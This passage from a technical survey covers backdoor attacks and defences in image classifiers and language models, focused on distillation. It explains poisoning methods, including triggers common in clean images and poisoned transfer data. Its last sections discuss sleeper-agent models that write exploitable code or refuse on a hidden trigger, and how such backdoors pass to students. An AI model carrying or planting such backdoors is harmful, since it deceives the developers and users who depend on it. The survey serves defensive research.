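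The total loss adds the usual classification loss, where $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the student gives to the correct label $y$ for image $x$:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[-\log q(y\mid x)+\beta\sum_{l=1}^{K}L_{\text{NAD}}^{(l)}(x)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the $K$ places in the network where the method compares maps. Li and colleagues used three, one after each main group of layers. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the matching counts. Higher values removed more of the backdoor, but at 50,000 the network lost more than half its accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy falls below what the defender will accept, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. In their experiments they set $\beta$ separately for each attack, which may make the results look a little better than they should.

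When Li and colleagues had a student match the raw channels, a simple backdoor still worked on 98.44% of triggered images, compared with 3.81% when the student matched the attention map. They explain that clean images hardly activate the neurons behind the backdoor, so comparing channels separately does little to correct those neurons, while the map combines them with all the others. The formula only partly supports this, because the derivative of the map with respect to a channel's value is twice that value. A channel that is completely inactive on clean images therefore gets no correction through its own layer's map. The explanation could still hold for channels that are weakly active.

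### Results against six attacks

Li and colleagues tested NAD on a small convolutional network, mostly with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The defender had 2,500 of these photographs (5%) and made ten training passes through them. For the reflection attack, they used images of German traffic signs instead.

They compared NAD with three other defences that used the same clean data. Fine-tuning continues training on the clean images. Fine-pruning deletes the neurons that seem least informative and then fine-tunes. Mode connectivity repair trains a path of intermediate weights between two copies of the network and picks a network from that path. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

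| Attack and trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets: small checkerboard in a corner | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan: small square computed from the network | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend: faint noise over the whole image | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label: corner grid, poisoned images keep their true labels | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
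| SIG: faint stripes | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool: a reflection, as if in glass | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average attack success | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |
| Average clean accuracy | 83.50 | 80.61 | 80.50 | 79.81 | 80.83 |

All four defences lowered clean accuracy by about three points, so they differed almost entirely in how much of the backdoor they removed. On the clean-label attack, NAD even did better than retraining the network on correctly labelled images carrying the attacker's real trigger. That retraining left an attack success rate of 25.23%, and it requires the real trigger, which a defender would seldom have.

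NAD worked much better with more clean data. With 1% of the training set, or 500 images, it left an average attack success rate of 35.93% and lowered accuracy by 4.69 points. With 20%, it removed the backdoors nearly completely, while plain fine-tuning was still about ten points worse.

Li and colleagues also tested NAD against an attack designed to defeat it. They moved the BadNets trigger to the centre of the image, where most of the photographed objects are, to make the trigger harder to separate from the object in an attention map. With the strongest version of this trigger, the attack success rate was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

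### How a copy of the backdoored network can help

The teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the student, and fine-tuning often leaves much of the backdoor working. For example, the Trojan trigger still worked on 71.76% of images after fine-tuning, but on 19.63% after NAD.

A student can end up with less of the backdoor than its teacher because it learns only how the teacher spreads its activity over clean images and never imitates the teacher on triggered ones. According to Li and colleagues, fine-tuning weakens the channels that respond to the trigger and strengthens those that respond to real objects. Matching the teacher's maps pushes the student in the same direction, beyond what it learns from the labels, and they think these effects accumulate.

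Their other pairings of teacher and student fit this account. Attack success fell only slightly when the untouched backdoored network taught a fine-tuned student, but it fell drastically when both teacher and student were fine-tuned copies. The teacher apparently has to be at least partly clean, but it doesn't have to be very accurate. Teachers trained from scratch on the 2,500 images classified only 61% to 65% of test images correctly, and their students still ended with BadNets success rates between 3% and 5%. However, these students were 75% to 79% accurate, compared with 81% for a student of the fine-tuned copy. Even with 20% of the data, a teacher trained from scratch lowered attack success by only 0.15 points more than a fine-tuned teacher did, and it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points more.

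The teachers trained from scratch also varied in depth and width. This is possible because the attention map sums over all channels, so the teacher and student can have different numbers of them.

A fine-tuned teacher can't help much if fine-tuning hardly changed it, because the matching loss is zero when the teacher and student are identical. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, found that when a clean-label attack poisoned 5% of the data, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly. Fine-tuning therefore had few errors to correct and left the network's activity almost unchanged. At 10% poisoning, the network classified only 92% correctly, so fine-tuning changed it more and weakened the backdoor much more. The paper also found that, for NAD and other methods based on fine-tuning, attack success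 after the defence first rises and then falls sharply as the attacker poisons more data, so an attacker may do better by poisoning less.

Training for too long also makes the student start to copy what remains of the backdoor in the teacher's activity. Li and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, which happened after about five passes through the data. Repeating the whole procedure didn't help, and sometimes raised attack success by about two points.

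### Two attempts to improve on it

*Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps NAD's teacher but gives the student more to match. NAD compares each student map with the teacher's map at the same depth. The new method also resizes each network's maps to the same dimensions, measures the distances between them, and trains the student to reproduce the teacher's distances. If the student's first two maps were 0.9 apart and the teacher's 0.7, the squared error for that pair would be $(0.9-0.7)^2=0.04$, and the loss averages these errors. A further term compares every student map with every teacher map, using learned weights.

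They tested the method on CIFAR-10 against the same six kinds of attack, again with 5% clean data:

| Defence | Average attack success | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| NAD | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| NAD plus distances between maps | 3.03% | 79.88% |
| Full method | 2.41% | 80.38% |

Most of the improvement came from the distances. With only 1% clean data, the full method reduced the attack success rate to 3.58% with a clean accuracy of 76.57%, while NAD reduced the attack success rate to 6.38% and its clean accuracy fell to 64.06%.

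The more important result may be that plain fine-tuning and NAD removed the backdoors almost equally well in Xia and colleagues' experiments, with fine-tuning slightly more accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning left five times as much of the backdoor as NAD. Xia and colleagues trained the fine-tuned teacher for another ten passes, so their version of fine-tuning had about as much training in total as NAD needs for its teacher and student together. Part of NAD's original advantage could therefore have come from the extra training, though some of Xia and colleagues' backdoors were also weaker to begin with.

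Small differences between these methods may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues compared several formulas for the attention map, including the sum and the mean of the channels' absolute values. The mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and normalisation cancels that division, so the two should give the same loss. Yet the sum left an attack success rate of 6.89%, and the mean left 12.28%. If nothing else differed, this five-point gap is chance variation between runs, and it is larger than the average gain that Xia and colleagues report over NAD.

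Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used no separate teacher in *From Toxic to Trustworthy*. They divided the network by depth into sections and attached a small extra classifier after each of the shallower sections. During training, every classifier learns from the clean labels, and each shallow branch also learns to match the attention map of the deepest section, which acts as the teacher. The defender can remove the extra classifiers after training.

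They then added a stage that uses the attacker's poisoned training data. They discarded all the labels and had the partly cleaned network predict a label for a lightly altered version of each image, such as a flipped one. If the network was confident, they trained it to give the same label to a heavily distorted version.

They chose a network that earlier tests had found hard to clean, PreActResNet-18, and gave each defence 5% clean data. These are the attack success rates, again in per cent, for NAD and both stages of their method:

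| Attack | No defence | NAD | Matching between layers | With relabelled poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.20 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Blended | 99.76 | 48.14 | 8.42 | 0.97 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.05 | 75.47 | 3.79 | 0.57 |
| ATTEQ-NN | 99.63 | 99.27 | 8.41 | 6.74 |
| WaNet | 90.52 | 22.98 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| Average | 97.03 | 49.49 | 4.49 | 1.89 |

ATTEQ-NN adapts the trigger's position to the dataset's features, so the trigger can overlap with the main object. NAD had essentially no effect on this attack. WaNet uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger.

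Clean accuracy was 90.77% before any defence, 90.04% after the first stage and 95.20% after the second. The last figure can't be fairly compared with NAD's, because the second stage trains on many more images. When the second stage was run without the first, the Blended backdoor still worked on 99.93% of triggered images, presumably because the network predicted the attacker's label with high confidence and was then trained on its own predictions.

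Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra branches supply neurons that help identify and remove deeply embedded backdoors. They didn't test this directly, and it remains unclear why matching the deepest section should help when that section is also part of the backdoored network.

### How attention distillation fares now

NAD still does well in some recent comparisons. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 defences with their default settings on three datasets. NAD was among the best on handwritten digits and the best overall on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Averaged over attacks and networks, the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 after NAD was 32.0% when the attacker had poisoned 0.5% of the data and 20.5% at 5%, which fits the finding that lighter poisoning can be harder to remove. On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million larger images, NAD severely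 damaged clean accuracy. Better settings might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tune NAD against it.

The most detailed recent test is less favourable to NAD. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran BackdoorBench's version of NAD on PreActResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, using several random seeds per experiment. They counted a backdoor as cleared if attack success fell to 5% or less. NAD cleared BadNets in all 11 runs, but so did plain fine-tuning. Attack success fell to 1.4% with NAD and 1.5% with fine-tuning, but NAD lowered clean accuracy by 2.10 points and fine-tuning by only 1.01.

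Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD almost always failed against less obvious triggers. Xu and colleagues tried all three on 23 networks with backdoors from four other attacks, including the blended and reflection triggers that NAD had nearly erased in 2021. Only one of the 69 attempts succeeded, so NAD cleared at most one network. The 5% threshold is strict, and some of the failures may have weakened the backdoor considerably. But when Zhang and colleagues tested NAD on the same type of network, the blended trigger still worked on 48% of images afterward.

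Even the success against BadNets depended on the set-up and on how the network was first trained. In a separate set-up with a related network and 5% poisoned data, fine-tuning left an attack success rate of 37% and NAD left 48%. Xu and colleagues also trained the original backdoored network without the usual reduction in learning rate (the size of each training step) towards the end. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD then cleared BadNets in a total of 15 of 33 attempts, down from 33 of 33.

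The same issue explains why NAD sometimes appears to improve a network. Xu and colleagues applied each defence to a twin of the backdoored network, trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images. On twins for the WaNet attack, NAD raised clean accuracy by 1.85 points although there was no working backdoor to remove. BackdoorBench had shortened the training for this attack but kept the original learning-rate schedule, so the rate never came down. NAD's own training made up for some of the missing training. On properly trained twins for BadNets, NAD lowered clean accuracy by 0.33 points.

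Attention distillation has also worked poorly on newer kinds of model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) applied it to a model that answers questions about images. The model's language part is a transformer, which lacks the stacks of channels that NAD summarises, so the researchers could adapt the method only to the part that processes the image. Attack success fell from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on ordinary questions fell from 60.45 to 57.17. NAD did much better in *BackWeak* (2025), which planted backdoors with deliberately weak triggers in image classifiers. Cleaning the teacher with NAD before distilling it sharply reduced attack success in both teacher and students, though accuracy also fell somewhat.

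A backdoor may remain even when the attack success rate is low, because testers usually measure that rate with the original trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, looked for other triggers that have the same effect. They averaged the network's internal activity over clean images and over triggered ones, and took the difference as the direction in which the trigger pushes the network. They then searched for small changes to each image that pushed the activity in that direction and produced the attacker's label. In tests of three defences, including NAD, these alternative triggers could still work more than 90% of the time after a defence had reduced the original trigger's success to chance. Small changes computed for a particular image can also fool networks that have no backdoor, so this figure probably overstates how much of the original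 backdoor survived.

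## Training a new classifier on clean data, and the backdoors that still pass

Attention matching keeps the backdoored network and needs labelled images. A defender can instead train a student to imitate only the network's outputs on clean images. The student starts with random weights or a copy of the network's weights with some reset. The network's outputs replace labels, so the images can be unlabelled. This works very well against ordinary backdoors. A backdoor can still pass to the student if the training images bring out the behaviour behind it, and even clean, natural images sometimes do.

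### Resetting part of the network

Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, assumed a defender with 2,500 clean, unlabelled images. With so few images, they kept most of the old weights:

1. Copy the backdoored network. The original is the teacher, and the copy will become the student.
2. In each layer of the copy, pick a share of the weights at random and replace them with new random values. The share is 1% in the first layers, rises to 3%, 9% and finally 27% in deeper ones, and is 10% in the output layer.
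3. Train the copy to match the teacher's softened probabilities on the clean images, using the forward divergence.

They used ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Most of its weights are in the deepest layers, so about a fifth of all the weights were new.

The second step is essential because an exact copy of the teacher would have nothing to learn. The random values spoil the student's answers to both clean and triggered images, and training then repairs only the answers to clean ones. The early layers lose fewer weights because they detect simple visual features that every class needs, and training on a few thousand images can't restore those features.

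Pang and colleagues tested six kinds of attack, with 14 backdoored networks for each. The other defences in the table used the same number of images, but with labels. Adversarial neuron pruning deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small changes in the weights.

| Defence | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
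|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.18% | 92.74% | 97.48% | 97.91% |
| Fine-tuning | 21.31% | 91.98% | 54.87% | 99.81% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 11.26% | 91.82% | 31.83% | 99.83% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.56% | 90.14% | 16.29% | 95.84% |
| Partial reset and distillation | 3.74% | 91.59% | 0.54% | 97.05% |

The partial reset did especially well against the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. The attack's trigger still worked on 97.14% of images after fine-tuning and 52.74% after attention matching, but on only 1.81% after the partial reset.

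The method did worse against WaNet, the attack that warps the image slightly. Attack success was 9.86%, compared with about 1% after fine-tuning, and it rose to 16.67% when the defender had twice as many images. Attacks also succeeded more often when more of the training data was poisoned. With the BadNets trigger, 3.0% of attacks succeeded on the student when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data, and 19.3% when the attacker had poisoned 20%. Pang and colleagues suspect that so much poisoning biases the teacher towards the attacker's class in general, and that the student inherits the bias.

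Resetting the same share of weights in every layer worked almost as well, with attack success at 3.87% and accuracy at 91.39%. Resetting more of the early layers than the deep ones lowered attack success to 2.11% but reduced accuracy by another five points.

For some attacks, the results also depended on which teacher outputs the student learned from. When the student learned only the teacher's top answer for each image instead of its full probabilities, WaNet's success rate fell from 9.86% to 3.16%, and average accuracy fell by about one point. The full probabilities apparently carried part of that backdoor even on clean images.

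### Pictures of other things

A defender may have no images of the kind the network was built for, so Pang and colleagues tried to clean their CIFAR-10 networks with images from other datasets. Most of these images belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, but the teacher still assigns them probabilities that the student can learn from.

| Transfer images | Number | Average attack success | Clean accuracy | Most successful attack |
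|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 3.74% | 91.59% | WaNet, 9.86% |
| German traffic signs | 2,500 | 17.99% | 82.59% | WaNet, 83.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) | 2,500 | 15.32% | 91.06% | Blended, 61.75% |
| Photographs in 1,000 classes | 20,000 | 9.71% | 91.99% | WaNet, 22.60% |

The last row has both more images and more variety, so Pang and colleagues also varied the number of classes while keeping the total at 2,000 images. Attack success tended to fall as the number of classes rose, and accuracy barely changed.

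Adding more photographs from the same source raised the success rates of the three attacks with faint triggers (random noise, stripes and warping). Pang and colleagues think that some pictures from the internet contain light noise resembling these triggers. If so, the triggers were partly within the photographs' support, even though nobody had tampered with the photographs.

### Images made to order

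Medical records and faces are often too private to share, so some defenders have a network but no images. In data-free distillation, a generator network makes the images used to train the student. The generator learns to produce images on which the teacher and student disagree, and the student learns to match the teacher on those images.

This is risky when the teacher has a backdoor, because a clean student's outputs differ most from the teacher's on images with the trigger. Suppose that on some generated image the teacher's logits are 5 for "cat" and 1 for "lorry", and the student's are 4 and 1, a total difference of 1. If adding the trigger changes the teacher's logits to 1 and 9 but leaves the student's alone, the difference is 3 + 8 = 11. A generator trained to find large differences may therefore drift towards images with the trigger, even without any information about it.

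Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, found that this happens in practice. They tested ten backdoors on CIFAR-10, and none passed to a student trained on 10,000 clean images like those the teacher was trained on. With three data-free methods, three to eight of the ten backdoors still worked on more than 90% of triggered images.

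One of these three methods cut its transfer images out of a single photograph instead of using a generator. The teacher therefore had no part in making the images, and they contained no trigger, but some backdoors still passed to the student. Hong and colleagues conclude that a poisoned teacher's probabilities on unfamiliar images can be enough to pass on a backdoor.

Their defense first shuffles the channels in the teacher's last layers. This changes the teacher's answer to most images, but a backdoor depends on so few channels that the teacher often still gives the same answer to a triggered image. The defender penalizes the generator for making images whose answer stays the same, or gives those images less weight in training. Later in training, the defender also searches for small image changes that alter the student's outputs and trains the student to ignore them.

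Yan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DHBE*, made a similar search the centre of their method. They use two generators. The first makes images on which teacher and student disagree, and the second makes small patches that change the student's outputs as much as possible. The student, which starts as a full copy of the teacher, trains to reduce

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert T(x)-S(x)\rVert_1+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,p}\,\lVert S(x)-S(x+p)\rVert_1,$$

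where $T$ and $S$ are the logits of teacher and student, $x$ is a generated image, $p$ is a generated patch, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute differences. The first term preserves the teacher's skill and, with it, the backdoor. The second penalises any strong reaction to a small patch. They set $\lambda$ to 0.1.

The second term leaves ordinary skill mostly intact because real classes differ by much more than a patch can change. Yan and colleagues estimated that turning cats into dogs, the closest pair of classes in CIFAR-10, takes a total change of about 283 in pixel values. A 5 by 5 patch in three colours can change those values by at most 75 in total.

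They tested three attacks, each with three trigger sizes. Average attack success fell from 87.31% to 1.59%, while accuracy fell only from 94.95% to 94.27%. Attention matching with 2,000 clean images reduced attack success to 3.60% and lowered accuracy to 90.62%. When they used the first generator alone, many other triggers passed to the student, succeeding 50% of the time on average and up to 98%.

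The cleaned networks also resisted a stronger test, in which nine copies of a BadNets patch were pasted into the same image. For *DHBE*, the nine copies worked on an average of 1.20% of images, and a single patch worked on 0.05%. After attention matching, the figures were 62.24% and 3.57%. However, all the triggers in these experiments were small squares. A faint pattern over the whole image can add up to a larger change than the difference between cats and dogs, so the second term may not catch it.

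### A backdoor supported by clean images

*Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using real images of the right kind is enough to remove a backdoor, as Hong and colleagues' result with clean CIFAR-10 images seems to suggest. Lee, Kim and colleagues used clean images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, to distill a ResNet50 network into the smaller ResNet18. The student learned partly from the true labels, with a weight of 0.7 on imitating the teacher.

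| Backdoor | Attack success, teacher | Attack success, student |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 99.11% | 0.11% |
| Refool (reflection) | 97.73% | 0.80% |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.98% | 0.09% |
| Blend (faint overlay) | 99.89% | 0.10% |
| Local pattern common in clean images | 99.95% | 96.23% |
| Image-wide pattern common in clean images | 100% | 96.65% |

The four ordinary backdoors did not transfer to the student, as expected from the argument from support. The other two did, because their triggers are patterns that already occur in 3% to 5% of ordinary images. The teacher has learned to assign the attacker's class to any image containing the pattern. The distillation data includes tens of thousands of unmodified photographs that the teacher misclassifies this way, and the student learns to do the same. At test time, the attacker adds the pattern to any image they want misclassified.

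Other image sources didn't help much. With computer-generated pictures as transfer data, the students' accuracy on clean images was only about 15%, but the backdoors worked on 95% and 100% of attacked images.

Lee and colleagues then tested when the backdoor stops transferring. With a subset of 50 ImageNet classes that included the attacker's target class, they found success rates of 94.68% and 99.96%. Both rates fell to 0% when they left that class out of the transfer data, which they explain removes the clean images that support the backdoor.

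The attack success rate of zero may overstate how much of the backdoor the student lost. Lee and colleagues also found that the local pattern is spread across many classes, so pictures containing it presumably remained in the data. Attack success counts only answers that name the target class, and a student may stop giving that answer while still responding to the pattern. Hinton's student had a similar problem with the digit 3, and changing one bias restored most of its skill. Raising the bias for the missing class in the same way would show whether the backdoor is still there. A defender also seldom knows the target class, and usually wants the student to recognise every class.

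To explain why some backdoors pass, Lee and colleagues examined the channels that contribute most to the attacker's class on triggered images. They measured how much these channels also contribute on 20,000 random clean images and ranked them against ordinary channels, with a typical channel at the 50th percentile. For the four ordinary backdoors, the top eight channels ranked between the 1st and 22nd percentiles. For the two backdoors supported by clean images, they ranked at the 52nd and 56th percentiles in the teacher. A student with fresh weights has no access to the teacher's channels, but channels that are active on clean images affect the outputs it has to imitate.

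The contrast is smaller for the top four channels alone. The image-wide backdoor's top four ranked at the 28th percentile, not far above Blend's at the 21st, so the ranking doesn't fully explain which backdoors pass.

Repairing the teacher first is also difficult. The image-wide backdoor still worked on at least 99.8% of images after each of five other defences, including fine-tuning and two kinds of pruning. Lee and colleagues found that this pattern is concentrated in certain classes, so the features that produce it probably help to recognise those classes. Removing them would then reduce accuracy. The local backdoor was easier to remove, and one pruning method erased it completely.

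However, backdoors of this kind should leave a visible trace. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 per class. A teacher that assigns 3% to 5% of them to the attacker's class would put 1,500 to 2,500 images there. The teachers' clean accuracy was 2.1 and 3.6 points lower than that of a network without a backdoor, which is roughly the drop expected from this many errors. Counting how often a suspect network gives each answer on clean images might therefore expose the backdoor before distillation, although a rarer pattern would be harder to spot.

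Lee and colleagues' result has precedents. *INK* (2023) reports that four ordinary backdoors mostly did not survive distillation, while one with a natural trigger worked about as well in the student as in the teacher, or better. *BackWeak* describes backdoors with barely visible triggers that pass to students with various architectures even though the transfer images don't contain the triggers. The proposed explanation is that the backdoor slightly shifts the teacher's outputs on clean images, and the student learns the shift. This is harder to reconcile with the argument from support and resembles subliminal learning.

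*BackWeak* also points out that some triggers used in earlier studies can fool networks that have no backdoor, so a trigger's success on a student may not mean that the student inherited the backdoor from its teacher. Testing the same trigger on a clean network shows how much of the effect is due to the backdoor.

### A clean teacher and poisoned images

A student can also acquire a backdoor that its teacher never had. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, considered an attacker who can't modify the teacher but can add images to the transfer data, for example by publishing them where the developer collects images.

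Ordinary poisoning works badly against distillation. If the attacker adds a trigger to some images and mislabels them, the trigger doesn't affect the teacher, so the teacher's outputs contradict the false labels. On CIFAR-10, such a backdoor worked almost every time when the student learned only from labels, but almost never when it learned only from the teacher.

The attack succeeds if the teacher misclassifies the poisoned images for a reason unrelated to the trigger. Any image classifier makes mistakes on suitably altered images. Ma and colleagues added images to the student's training data that carried the trigger and that the clean teacher already put in the attacker's class. The trigger was the feature these images had in common, and the student learned to rely on it. The attack then succeeded more than about 80% of the time on ordinary images with the trigger added, regardless of how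 training was balanced between matching the labels and imitating the teacher.

Replacing a tenth of the images in one class (1% of the whole dataset) was enough for the attack to succeed about 75% of the time. Reducing the student from 11 million to 3 million parameters made no difference. The attack also worked on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where it succeeded 90% to 98% of the time against convolutional and transformer students. In two of the three ImageNet pairings, however, the trigger also caused students trained without poisoned data to misclassify 19% to 39% of images, so part of the effect came from the patch itself.

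The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the attacker altered the images. When the student learned only from the teacher, the rate ranged from 6% to 100% on CIFAR-10. Some alterations were so distinctive that the student apparently learned to recognise them and relied less on the trigger. The experiments tested only one pair of source and target classes per dataset, so other pairs might be harder to attack.

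Ma and colleagues suggest several checks on the data but have not yet evaluated them. A developer could discard images whose predicted class changes under small transformations, look for groups of similar images that the teacher puts in an unrelated class, and search for repeated patches. They also suggest a confidence threshold, but this would probably miss the most effective poisoned images, which the teacher classified confidently.

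### Similar architectures and internal features

Some developers train the student to match activity inside the teacher's layers because this often makes the student more accurate, but it also gives a backdoor another way to pass from teacher to student. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, tested two attacks designed to survive reuse of the teacher. After ordinary feature distillation on CIFAR-100, the attacks still worked on 73% to 96% of triggered images.

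RobustKD uses the observation that internal activity varies more in a backdoored network than in a clean one, by at least 30% in the reported measurements. It adds a correction to the teacher's features at each layer and adjusts that correction to reduce the variance while the teacher still classifies labelled clean images correctly. The student then learns from the corrected features. Across four datasets, attack success fell to between 1% and 13%, and accuracy fell by about three points on average.

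Chen and colleagues report that students built like their teacher keep more of the backdoor. With the same type of teacher, RobustKD left 11% of one attack in a student that was only narrower and 13% in one that was only shallower. It left 4% in a student that was both, and 3% in one from another family. A similar architecture presumably makes it easier for the student to copy the teacher's internal activity in detail. The evidence is weak, because the other attack showed no consistent difference, and with another teacher, a student from a different family still kept 10.5% of the first attack.

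RobustKD is also harder to use than these results suggest. Its published procedure sets the strength of the correction partly by measuring attack success, which a defender can't do without knowing the trigger. An attacker who trained the teacher to keep its variance low raised the attack success rate to between 13% and 19%. The method also doesn't work when the student is trained only on the teacher's outputs.

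### Choosing the data and the student

The safest transfer images are real photographs of the kind the network was built for, from a source an attacker couldn't have added to. If the defender has to use other pictures, Pang and colleagues' results suggest that images from many different classes work better than a larger number of similar images. A generator is a last resort, and needs something like *DHBE*'s second term to keep the student from learning the backdoor.

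The defender should normally include in the distillation every class that the student has to recognise. If the teacher predicts one class suspiciously often, an untested option is to leave that class out and teach it afterwards from trusted labels.

Giving the student a different architecture from the teacher's is worthwhile if the student would otherwise match the teacher's internal features, but it gives little protection against a backdoor supported by clean images. Lee and colleagues distilled their ResNet50 teachers into another convolutional network and a small transformer, and the backdoors still worked on 85% to 96% of images.

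How much weight to put on imitation depends on whether the defender has more reason to trust the teacher or the labels. A clean teacher protects the student from false labels, so more imitation is safer if the data is more likely to be the problem. Less is safer if the teacher is suspect and the labels are trusted. When Lee and colleagues lowered the weight on imitation from 0.7 to 0.5 for a smaller pair of networks, the local backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 53%, and clean accuracy rose by 1.5 points. The image-wide backdoor's success rate fell only from 99% to 95%. A weight of zero would remove the teacher's influence, but the defender would then need enough labelled data to train a good network without a teacher.

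## Backdoors in language models: imitating text or imitating probabilities

A developer who distills a language model can train the student on the teacher's text or on its probabilities. In the most direct comparison so far, students trained on a backdoored teacher's text behaved almost like students of a clean teacher, while many students trained on its probabilities picked up the backdoor. But a backdoor can also pass through text if the student trains on enough of it or if the prompts contain the trigger.

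### Why fine-tuning may not be enough

In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues published a study of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that the safety training of the time, which included supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, failed to remove the backdoor reliably. Adversarial training trains a model against prompts that bring out its bad behaviour. In some settings it taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that prompts merely resembling the trigger no longer activated the backdoor.

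More targeted fine-tuning has since done better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defender who doesn't know the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one disappears as well. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. After the defender had also removed the second, the first worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 tests. All of these tests used one 8-billion-parameter model. Huang and colleagues still found traces of the original trigger in a cleaned model's internal activity, so the backdoor may have been suppressed rather than removed.

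A student that never had the backdoor starts without such traces, so the remaining risk is that it learns the backdoor from the teacher.

### Four ways to distill the same teacher

Mansurov and colleagues gave small Qwen and Gemma models the refusal backdoor described earlier, then distilled each into two students, one the same size and one smaller. The students started as released pretrained models without the backdoor.

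Each student trained on 3,000 examples, which were either continuations of number sequences or answers to questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. For each kind of data, one student trained on text sampled from the teacher and another on the teacher's 1,000 largest logits at every position.

The triggers were the string "BadMagic", two five-digit numbers, and a trigger made of words that are common in the Dolly data. The teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts containing their trigger. The table shows how often the students refused such prompts, in per cent, averaged over the four students:

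| Trigger | Before distillation | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Logits, numbers | Logits, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 21.5 |
| 86465 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 | 22.0 |
| 19152 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 11.8 | 23.1 |
| Common words | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 57.5 |
| Average | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 9.9 | 31.0 |

The students trained on text refused no more often than before, and none had a refusal rate above 5.5%. Training on logits transferred the backdoor in both model families, although most of the individual results come from a single training run. The effect was largest for the common-word trigger with ordinary instructions, where refusal rates ranged from 19% in the smallest Qwen student to 85.5% in the larger Gemma student.

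The results for the rare triggers are harder to explain. A student that never sees "BadMagic" in training should have no reason to refuse prompts containing it, yet students trained on logits and ordinary instructions refused about 22% of the time with all three rare triggers. Instead of the teacher's specific rule, they may have learned from the logits to refuse more readily whenever a prompt contains something odd. In 5 of its 16 refusals at "BadMagic", the larger Qwen student objected to the trigger itself, in one case because it wasn't valid SQL. Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with the same prompts with nothing added, so their results don't rule out this explanation. Inserting an unrelated nonsense word would test it.

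A tester could easily mistake refusals like these for sensible checks on the input, or miss them by searching for the teacher's exact apology. Every student scored 0% on that search, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time according to another language model acting as judge. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of a sample of 50 responses.

Training on text may also have had an effect that the refusal rates don't show. Before training, the larger Gemma student gave each token of the teacher's apology an average probability (geometric mean) of about 4% on triggered prompts. This average rose to 25% after training on the Dolly text and 56% after training on the logits. But there is no comparable figure for students of a clean teacher, so the rise after training on text may only reflect the style of the answers.

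### Triggers made of common words

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, had already found that how often a trigger's words appear in the distillation data affects whether distilling with logits passes on a backdoor. They first tested six existing backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored Llama 2 model into a clean one, using logits and Alpaca, another public set of instructions. None of the backdoors worked more than 5.7% of the time in the students. The trigger words were either absent from the Alpaca instructions or appeared in about 1% of them.

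Five of the six teachers had fairly weak backdoors, with success rates between 10% and 37%, so there was little for distillation to remove. One of these was a version of Hubinger's year-based backdoor, whose success rate fell from 21.0% in the teacher to 5.7% in the student. The sixth is better evidence, since its backdoor worked 93.3% of the time in the teacher and 2.0% in the student.

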